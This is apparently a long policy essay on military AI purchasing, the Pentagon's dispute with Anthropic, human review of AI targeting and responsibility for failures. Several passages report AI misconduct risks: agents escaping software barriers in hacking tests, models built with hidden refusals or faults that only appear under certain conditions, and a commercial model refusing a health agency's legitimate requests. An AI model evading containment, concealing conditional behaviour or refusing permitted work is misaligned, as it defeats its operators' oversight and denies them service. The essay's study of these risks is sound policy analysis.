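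A defence ministry buys from the same firms. OpenAI's models are on GenAI.mil, for example. Changing supplier would not necessarily help, because more than one developer has had the problem. The ministry should therefore treat an agent roughly as it would a new employee who might be a spy. Each agent needs its own account with few permissions, passwords that expire, and logs that it cannot alter. Tests of hacking ability should take place on machines with no physical connection to a live network, because an agent might get around a software barrier or a tired engineer might set it up wrongly.

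These precautions are hardest to apply where the military most wants agents. A cyber defence agent needs access to live systems to be useful, and an agent that attacks enemy networks needs the same skills that caused the trouble in 2026. If such an agent accidentally enters a neutral country's network, that country may not believe the intrusion was unintentional.

### Authorisation to operate

To get an authorisation to operate, the security approval for US military networks, a system's owner describes the system's connections and the data it will hold, and adds the protections that data requires. An assessor tests the protections and lists the remaining weaknesses. An official then decides whether they are tolerable and for how long.

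If 20 offices want the same chatbot, 20 assessors might test the same encryption. Under reciprocity, one office accepts another's authorisation instead, and Holland & Knight report that the Pentagon wants this to happen quickly. Reciprocity avoids a lot of repeated work, but only part of the evidence remains valid in the new office.

| Evidence from the first office | Is it still valid in the second? |
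|---|---|
| The supplier's code, encryption and data centre are secure | Yes, if the version is the same |
| The tool resists hostile instructions | Only if it reads similar documents and has similar permissions |
| The connections to other systems are safe | No |
| The right people can see the data | No |
| A breach would do limited harm | No |

Suppose the US Navy authorises a chatbot to answer questions about travel rules. The Army accepts that authorisation and connects the chatbot to its email and a supply database. The software is the same, but an attacker could now use an email to reach stock data through the chatbot, a risk no assessor has considered. It would be sensible for the Army to reuse the Navy's test report, assess only what differs and have its own official decide whether to authorise the chatbot. The Navy would also need a list of everyone relying on its report, because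 any flaw its assessor missed would be in all their networks.

An authorisation does not cover whether the supplier will remain a willing partner. In June 2025 the Pentagon and another agency cleared Anthropic's Claude for Impact Level 5, the level that GenAI.mil's chatbots now have. The company also gained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

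### The "any lawful use" clause

The January memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July 2026. Under such a clause, the supplier may not restrict any lawful government use. The department had already demanded this of Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, during negotiations over GenAI.mil. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed.

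Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both had always been in its terms for the department. They were only contractual, because the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the limits technically. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

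An "any lawful use" clause doesn't change what a model has learned to refuse. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A commander would worry more about such refusals than about contract terms. Testing can reveal many of them beforehand, and a contract can require the supplier to fix the ones that testing finds.

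### The supply-chain designation in court

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges to designations under each law go to a different court, so the company sued in both California and Washington. In the spring, the California court issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) reviews the injunction for other military AI contractors. The two courts later reached opposite results.

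| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Meaning of the law | It covers an "adversary" who might "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system | It covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, whatever the motive |
| View of the risk | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse permitted work |
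| Constitution | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and gave it no fair hearing | No violation |

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions because they were applying a different law, which does not require bad intentions. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in department work, but the ruling does not exclude Claude from the rest of the government.

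The courts also focused on different dangers. In a four-page memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In the California case, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not do so. A deployed model is a fixed copy that the company cannot reach. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court was more concerned with how Anthropic designs Claude, which the company does control for every future version. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

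This worry has some technical basis, since a fault that appears only under certain conditions can go undetected through many tests. But it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it is a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly. To justify excluding only Anthropic, the Pentagon must also assume that a company that has openly refused some uses is more likely to build hidden refusals into its product. One could as easily argue that a company with secret plans would have signed the contract and kept quiet. The government's conduct also fits poorly with fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

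Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

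### Who should set the limits on lawful use

The government's argument rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the people who make and carry out the laws on war and surveillance. If a company such as Anthropic can forbid a lawful use, its unelected executives are making part of the country's defence policy. This matters more when only a few companies make the best models, and most of all in wartime. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a commander could reasonably dislike having to make even one such call.

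The weakest premise is that the law is a sufficient limit. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, some lawful surveillance may be of a kind that legislators never considered. The government's defenders can reply that Congress should then write a new law, and that a software company should not fill the gap in the meantime. I think that is a good reply in principle, but it is less reassuring for people who are under surveillance before Congress acts.

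Anthropic bases its argument about weapons on its knowledge of its product. A company that makes helicopter engines may refuse to sell one for a use it thinks unsafe, and few people would call that a veto over military operations. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Tests could settle whether Claude is reliable enough, so on this argument the limit should end once Claude passes them. The department can reply that its own testers know more about weapons than Anthropic does.

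Reliability is a weaker argument for the limit on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But a perfectly accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, and the company objected to that too. The company is entitled to make this moral objection, but the department has less reason to defer to it than to a warning about a technical fault.

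Neither argument settles what the government may do to a company that refuses. Someone can believe that elected governments should set the limits and also that the government should simply buy elsewhere when a supplier declines. The California court stressed that the department is free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier.

A contract could let a supplier raise technical doubts without giving it a veto. The supplier would state in writing which uses it considers unreliable, and a named official would have to respond before going ahead. A company with a moral objection would still have to turn down the contract. The arrangement also works only if suppliers feel safe giving warnings. In the memo, Michael counted it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. The court record does not show whether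 their question was about ethics or about whether Claude could do the job, and other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask either kind of question.

### British reliance on American suppliers

Another risk is that the US government could cut off Britain's AI. In March 2025, during the war with Russia, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images for several days. US courts can also order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Critics, including some MPs, have raised such concerns about the Ministry of Defence's contracts with the American software company Palantir.

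The Anthropic dispute shows how a country could be affected without being a target. If an American contractor removes Claude from a product to keep its Pentagon business, British users of the same product will probably lose Claude too.

A model that runs in an American company's data centre could stop working the day American cooperation ended. Defenders of the present arrangement can cite Britain's decades of reliance on American Trident missiles as a precedent, but a missile already aboard a British submarine would still work for at least some time after cooperation ended. A fixed copy of the model on British servers would also keep working. It would slowly become outdated, and Britain would have to protect the weights from theft, but a headquarters could go on working while ministers looked for a replacement.

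Building equivalent models at home would be far more expensive. Companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Britain's £180 million scheme for domestic AI firms is about a thousandth of that. Software for swapping models, such as Arondite's, is a more realistic use of the money, but it offers limited protection if all the models worth swapping to are American.

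### What a contract should secure

GAO's audit, published in April 2026, examined 13 AI purchases by the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. The sample is too small to represent all federal buying, but it shows how weak contracts cause problems later. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries, and they are now adding performance requirements to later contracts. Another agency bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot it had not asked for.

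Leaving aside liability for harm, four terms matter most for safety and security.

| Term | What the ministry needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | The right to test every version, including with simulated attacks and questions the supplier has not seen | The US disaster agency, FEMA, used an existing contract to save time and could not require testing after the award |
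| Notice of changes | Warning before the supplier changes the model, its filters or its standing instructions | A tool that passed its tests starts behaving differently and nobody knows why |
| Incident disclosure | Prompt reports of serious failures, including those in the supplier's own tests | The ministry learns about a dangerous agent from the news |
| Ability to switch | Rights to its data and the model's outputs, open technical interfaces and continued service during the change | FEMA could not share a damage-assessment tool's outputs with its partners because it had not obtained the rights |

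Suppliers and militaries have to disclose incidents to each other. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. This helps secrecy, but it also means a supplier will not learn of failures on a classified network unless the military reports them.

Buyers have the most power to obtain these terms before they sign. The US Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for its new infantry combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet. Refusing would have been much harder once crews had trained with the software. A buyer's protections also depend on the type of agreement. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, outside the normal federal purchasing rules. Such agreements are more flexible but don't always include the usual protections,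 so officials have to remember to ask for them.

Officials who buy AI get little help from their colleagues' experience. GAO found that none of the four agencies it reviewed required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI, and officials at all four said they had to work out how to do it themselves. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy. A shared file of contract clauses that worked or failed would cost very little.

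Organisations can also easily overestimate their ability to switch suppliers until they try. On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. When the appeals court ruled more than three weeks after that deadline, the removal was apparently still under way, although the litigation may have slowed it. A headquarters could test how well it would cope without its usual model by running an exercise for one day on its second supplier's model and then for another day with no model.

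## Human judgement as a safeguard

When a ministry cannot show that an AI system is reliable enough by itself, it often promises that a person will make the final decision. That promise reduces the risk only if the person catches the system's mistakes.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a decision-support system flags a building as a possible enemy command post, and an officer has to approve or refuse the strike. Before deciding, the officer needs time to examine the evidence and to ask for more if it is unclear.

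The evidence also has to be independent of the system. If the officer checks the proposal against the same outdated record that the system used, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Iran, even an hour's study will not reveal the mistake, though a photograph taken that morning might.

Training should cover how the system usually fails and include cases where its proposals are wrong, because officers who see only correct proposals learn that the right answer is to approve.

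Officers also need the authority to refuse. As with the counter-drone approvals, officers will tend to approve doubtful cases if they have to explain refusals but not approvals. Counting refusals is a simple way to check for this. If one proposal in ten is wrong and an officer has approved 500 in a row, the review is almost certainly not working.

Finally, the workload has to be small enough for all this to remain true of the last case in a shift.

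### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose a system scans 1,000 objects, of which ten are real targets, and it correctly classifies 95% of the targets and 95% of the other objects. On average, it flags 9.5 of the ten targets and wrongly flags 49.5 of the other 990 objects. Only about 16% of its 59 flags are therefore real targets.

If a reviewer then removes 80% of the false flags and keeps every true one, which is an optimistic assumption, 9.5 targets and 9.9 false flags remain. Only about half of the approved list is correct.

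If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, the work takes nearly ten hours. If the system scans ten times as many objects and the unit gets no more staff, the reviewer can either spend one minute on each flag or keep to ten minutes and leave most flags unreviewed. The table assumes that a hurried reviewer removes only 20% of the false flags.

| | 1,000 objects, ten minutes per flag | 10,000 objects, one minute per flag | 10,000 objects, ten minutes per flag |
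|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the system | 59 | 590 | 590 |
| Flags reviewed | 59 | 590 | 59 |
| Real targets approved | 9.5 | 95 | 9.5 |
| False targets approved | 9.9 | 396 | 9.9 |
| Share of the list that is right | 49% | 19% | 49% |

In the hurried case, ten times as many objects produce 40 times as many false targets. Even if haste did not affect the reviewer, there would be 99 false targets instead of about ten. The careful reviewer avoids this increase, but the unit then gains nothing from the extra scanning, and a commander who has paid for a faster system is unlikely to accept that for long.

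### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers may also judge poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds, they tried to identify ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser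 as extensively tested or still in testing.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If so, a short introductory course could leave military staff more trusting of AI but no better at catching its mistakes. However, these figures include helpful changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also changed their answers most often when the advice came from an extensively tested human analyst, so some of this is ordinary deference to experts.

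*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, but the level of testing made almost no difference to the comparison group.

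If the reviewer in the example above accepted false flags at the same rate as the cadets, about four false flags would remain and 70% of the list would be correct. At the public's rate, nine would remain and about half of the list would be correct.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study cannot show that it does. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit.

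The rate in real operations is probably higher than 8%. The AI's advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, which would make people wary. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently very accurate. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a list of flagged targets sees the machine's answer first. A unit could copy the experiment by mixing in some unflagged images and hiding the flags until the officer has made a judgement, although this would add to the workload.

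The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this is weak evidence of distrust. The number of trials suggests that the figure includes people who were already right and kept their answer. Distrust would be a serious problem, because a reviewer who distrusts the system will dismiss real targets.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

No experiment of this kind reproduces months of boredom followed by a few seconds of danger. Crews of the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, faced both during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes what happened.

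The Patriot air defence system fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where there are many more friendly aircraft to hit by mistake.

In the first mistake, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on its radar, and the unit shot the aircraft down in self-defence. Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode.

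Later, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18. The two shoot-downs killed three airmen and made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war.

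People could have intervened both times. The second look was a sensible safeguard, but it depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, that "ready" now meant "fire". An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had trusted the system, as their training and commanders had taught them to. Their training had relied on rote drills, and the Army had shortened it after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper.

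The general in charge of air defence later asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley favours longer training with difficult cases, but he thinks people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. In his view, it is often unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

If Hawley is right, for some jobs no amount of training will make human supervision a reliable safeguard. He still accepts a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, because people would be too slow. Safety then has to come from limits on where and when the system may fire. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. This protected friendly aircraft. The permission would often have come too late to stop a missile, but fortunately no more came.

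### Short reviews of Lavender's targets

Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation of it in April 2024, based on testimony from six intelligence officers. Utrecht University's summary of the investigation puts the number of people marked at 37,000 at its peak. In Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), one source said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence.

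The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the investigation put the error rate at 10%. If that means one in ten marked people was not a militant, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that the target is male would catch such a mistake only if the person was a woman or a girl.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly eight weeks' work for 20 officers. An army at war could probably find 20 officers, so if the reports are accurate, the reviews were short more because the army chose speed than because it lacked staff.

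Better training in spotting errors might not have helped either. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* states that officers approved strikes in 20 seconds although they knew that Lavender misidentified people. The officers did not believe the system was always right, so this was not automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the people who wrote the procedures are at fault.

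Israel denies the allegations. Its military said that the system's output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept, citing later reporting by the Washington Post.

The officers' accounts are specific and broadly agree, but there are only six and outsiders cannot check them. The military's reply settles little, because a 20-second approval is also a human decision. Records of how long each review took, which files the officer opened and how many targets the officers refused would settle most of the dispute. Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, somebody decided how likely it had to be that a person was a militant before a strike was acceptable, and that one judgement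 applied to thousands of people.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

Governments disagree about how much human involvement to require and at what point. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

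The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch pointed out that the 2023 revision left this ambiguity in place. The directive does not say whether someone must judge each target or can make one judgement for a whole mission. Neither the standard nor the directive's senior review covers software that is not part of a weapon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the standard does not bind the CIA. A flexible word does allow the level of human involvement to vary, and a gun that protects a ship from missiles clearly needs less of it than a strike on a building.

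Many campaigners and some governments prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. It usually means that a person understands the weapon and the target, has enough information to decide, and can intervene in time. This is more demanding than a requirement on the weapon's design alone, because it also covers what the person actually does. There is no agreement on how much information is enough, or how long a weapon may search for a target before control lapses. A very strict reading might ban homing missiles that navies have used for decades.

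American officials have objected that control is not the same as judgement. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, by firing whenever the system recommends it. This is a fair criticism of the word "control", but that operator would also meet a standard that only requires the design to allow judgement.

| Case | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" |
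|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode in 2003 | Arguably met, since operators could stop a launch | Probably not met, since an officer did not realise that his order would fire a missile |
| A 20-second approval of a name on a list | Does not apply if the software is not part of a weapon | Not met on most readings |
| A drone that searches a valley for one model of tank | Could be met when the commander sets the area and time limit | Disputed |

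In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the American standard more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the bill would also require humans to keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force.

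The records would be very useful after an accident. Most of the other requirements concern equipment, and Patriot already had much of it in 2003. Its manufacturer described it as having a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Hawley writes that air defence systems also had to be under "positive human control", but that nobody had clearly defined the term and officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". A minimum review time and a maximum number of cases per shift would be cruder rules, but an inspector could check whether a unit followed them.

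### Comparing people with and without AI

Defenders of military AI reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20% of wartime casualties. In 1988 the American ship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. On that account, the crew would have prevented these deaths by trusting the system more.

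The defenders are right that the fair comparison is with human performance, not perfection. A ministry could make that comparison by randomly assigning past cases, in which the truth is now known, to staff alone, the AI alone or staff with the AI. All three groups would work under realistic time pressure, and the ministry would count both the false targets approved and the real ones missed. It would need about 435 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% error rate and a 5% one. If staff with the AI did no better than the AI alone, the ministry could no longer call their review a safeguard.

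The ministry would also have to count total errors, because AI changes how many targets a headquarters can strike. If AI halves the error rate but allows ten times as many strikes, there will be five times as many wrong ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra strikes achieve, which the trial could not show.

AI also changes how many people are involved. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. A trial that compared one analyst with AI against one without it would not measure the effect of removing nearly 2,000 people, any of whom might have noticed that something was wrong.

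## Who answers when a system fails

If 20 people now do targeting work that once took 2,000, an investigator has fewer people to question after a mistake, and each of them may have seen less of how it happened. The investigator also has to specify what "responsible" means, because the person who caused the harm, the person to blame, the person who is accountable and the person who is liable can be four different people.

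Suppose a clerk copies a chatbot's fuel estimate into an order. The estimate is too low, a convoy runs out of fuel, and a soldier breaks a leg while walking for help. The clerk helped cause the injury, because correcting the figure would have given the convoy enough fuel. The clerk is to blame if they did something wrong that they could have avoided, but they are hardly to blame if a supervisor had told them that the chatbot's figures needed no checking. The officer who approved the chatbot for this work is accountable, which means they must explain the decision, even if it was a good one, to someone who is entitled to ask and can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment. A British soldier could claim compensation for the injury even if everyone had behaved sensibly, because the armed forces have a no-fault scheme.

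At least seven parties might have to answer for a failure.

| Who | What they control | Who can demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to accept one output | The commander, or a military court |
| Commander | Where, when and against whom the unit uses the system | Higher command and military prosecutors |
| Release authority | Whether the system enters service, and with what limits | The head of the department |
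| Programme leader | The schedule, the budget and much of what the release authority hears | The release authority and ministers |
| Minister | Priorities, staffing and the pressure to hurry | The legislature and voters |
| Supplier | Design, testing and warnings | The customer and the civil courts |
| State | All of its own people in the rows above | Other states and international courts |

People lower in the table usually influence more cases, but any one failure is harder to trace to them. An investigator who starts at the top of the table and stops at the first mistake will nearly always stop at the operator.

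### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to blame at all. Andreas Matthias made this argument in 2004 about learning machines in general, and called the result a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it.
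2. The designers of a weapon that learns cannot foresee what it will attack.
3. The commander who sends it out cannot control what it attacks.
4. Nobody can punish the weapon, so it makes no sense to blame it.
5. Nobody else is to blame.
6. Therefore, when the weapon kills the wrong people, nobody is to blame.

Sparrow adds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

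Critics of the second premise say that designers can foresee kinds of failure even if they cannot foresee each instance. If tests show that a detector misidentifies most vehicles in snow, its designers know that it will pick wrong targets in a winter campaign, though not which ones. Sparrow replies that designers who disclose such limits have done their part, and that the blame then belongs to whoever uses the weapon anyway. This is a good reply, but it means that someone is still to blame. It also doesn't excuse designers who didn't test in snow, or who did and didn't disclose the results.

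The third premise seems too broad. A gunner cannot steer a shell in flight, yet armies hold commanders responsible for where they fire. The commander of an autonomous drone still chooses the area, the time limit and the type of target. Defenders of the argument answer that a shell usually lands near the aiming point and its errors follow a known pattern, whereas a learning system may go wrong anywhere within its range. But a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do should keep it away from civilians, and one who doesn't is reckless. The premise is probably true in the remaining case, where a commander had good test evidence and took sensible precautions but the weapon still did something no test had revealed.

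A developer could retrain or delete a faulty model, which could be called punishment. Sparrow thinks real punishment requires something that can suffer, which today's targeting software presumably can't. He is probably right, but people can still be to blame for what a machine does. Engineers can be to blame for a bridge collapse even though nobody can punish the bridge. The inability to punish a weapon matters only if the weapon acts so independently that its users are no longer to blame. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but are too young to take full blame. Most people blame the adults who armed the children, which counts against his conclusion.

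The fifth premise is the weakest. It leaves out the release authority, who decided that the weapon was reliable enough, and the leaders who decided how much testing to pay for. They may not have foreseen a particular death, but they accepted a rate of error. If they set that rate honestly and for good reasons, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths that follow, as when the brakes fail on a well-maintained truck. Even then, they are accountable for accepting that rate, and the state can still be liable for compensation.

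### Moral crumple zones

In practice, the wrong person often gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who chose it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which their training had barely prepared them to do. Many accounts of the crash focused on pilot error.

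The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 is a military example of an operator in a crumple zone, since the software had been set up so that "ready" meant "fire". But not every operator who gets the blame is in one. The Israeli officers who reportedly approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds, knowing that some were wrong, had at least some control. An investigator can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the operator had time, independent evidence, suitable training and the authority to refuse. If the operator lacked most of these, whoever designed the job should get most of the blame.

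### Commanders, states and war torts

Command responsibility allows a court to convict commanders for crimes their subordinates committed. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty if they had effective control over the forces, "knew or should have known" that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or report the crimes.

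Command responsibility fits AI failures badly because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, and an analyst who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks usually hasn't either, since most war crimes require intent or something close to it. Some lawyers would treat an autonomous weapon as a subordinate, which would make a commander guilty for continuing to use it after it had repeatedly hit civilians. That commander could probably be convicted anyway for launching the later attacks. The doctrine's "should have known" test is more useful in disciplinary cases, where an army can demote someone for carelessness without proving a crime.

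A state is responsible, and owes full reparation, when its armed forces breach international law, even if no individual is guilty. That law includes a duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. But a strike that kills civilians after proper checks may be lawful. Even when there is a breach, victims usually have nowhere to sue, because states are generally immune in other countries' courts and international courts can mostly hear a case only if the state consents.

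Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states pay for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong that entitles the victim to compensation. Under her proposal, a state would be liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful acts that harm civilians. Families would no longer have to identify the programmer, analyst or officer who made the mistake, and governments would have a financial reason to prevent mistakes.

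That reason may be weak. At $100,000 for each death (an illustrative figure), a strike that killed 150 people would cost $15 million, about the price of seven Tomahawk cruise missiles. A government at war might pay and carry on. Critics also doubt that states would join such a scheme, particularly those that kill the most civilians. Both points are fair, but they mainly show that war torts couldn't replace criminal law. Families would still be better off than they are with the voluntary payments some armies make now, usually without admitting fault.

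### Suing the supplier

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned, and his family argued that he couldn't get out because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met. The court reasoned that the government must make trade-offs when it designs weapons, and that juries should not second-guess those trade-offs in lawsuits against the company that built what the government chose. An ordinary commercial AI model does not clearly meet the three conditions.

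1. **The government approved reasonably precise specifications.** The Pentagon specified the security level for the chatbots on GenAI.mil, but the companies had already decided what data to train them on and how they should answer. A supplier could argue that officials approved the design by testing and accepting the model. Lower courts have generally wanted more than a rubber stamp, so this would probably work only for a version that officials had shaped in detail.
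2. **The equipment conformed to them.** If a contract requires a detector to find 90% of tanks, a detector that misses one tank in ten conforms, and the soldiers whom that tank kills have no claim. If the contract does not mention the behaviour that caused the harm, there is nothing for the model to conform to.
3. **The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.** This rewards suppliers for disclosing bad test results. But it covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that tests less has less to disclose. A general notice that the model "can make mistakes" should not be enough, because every buyer knows that already.

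AI companies therefore seem more exposed than the makers of helicopters. A claimant must still prove that a defect in the model caused the injury, and few people can say why a language model gave a particular answer. The best evidence may also be on a classified network.

US service members can often sue only the supplier, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that they cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. If *Boyle* also protects the supplier, an injured soldier has only military and veterans' benefits. British soldiers have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence since 1987, and in 2013 the UK Supreme Court let families take claims over poorly protected vehicles to trial.

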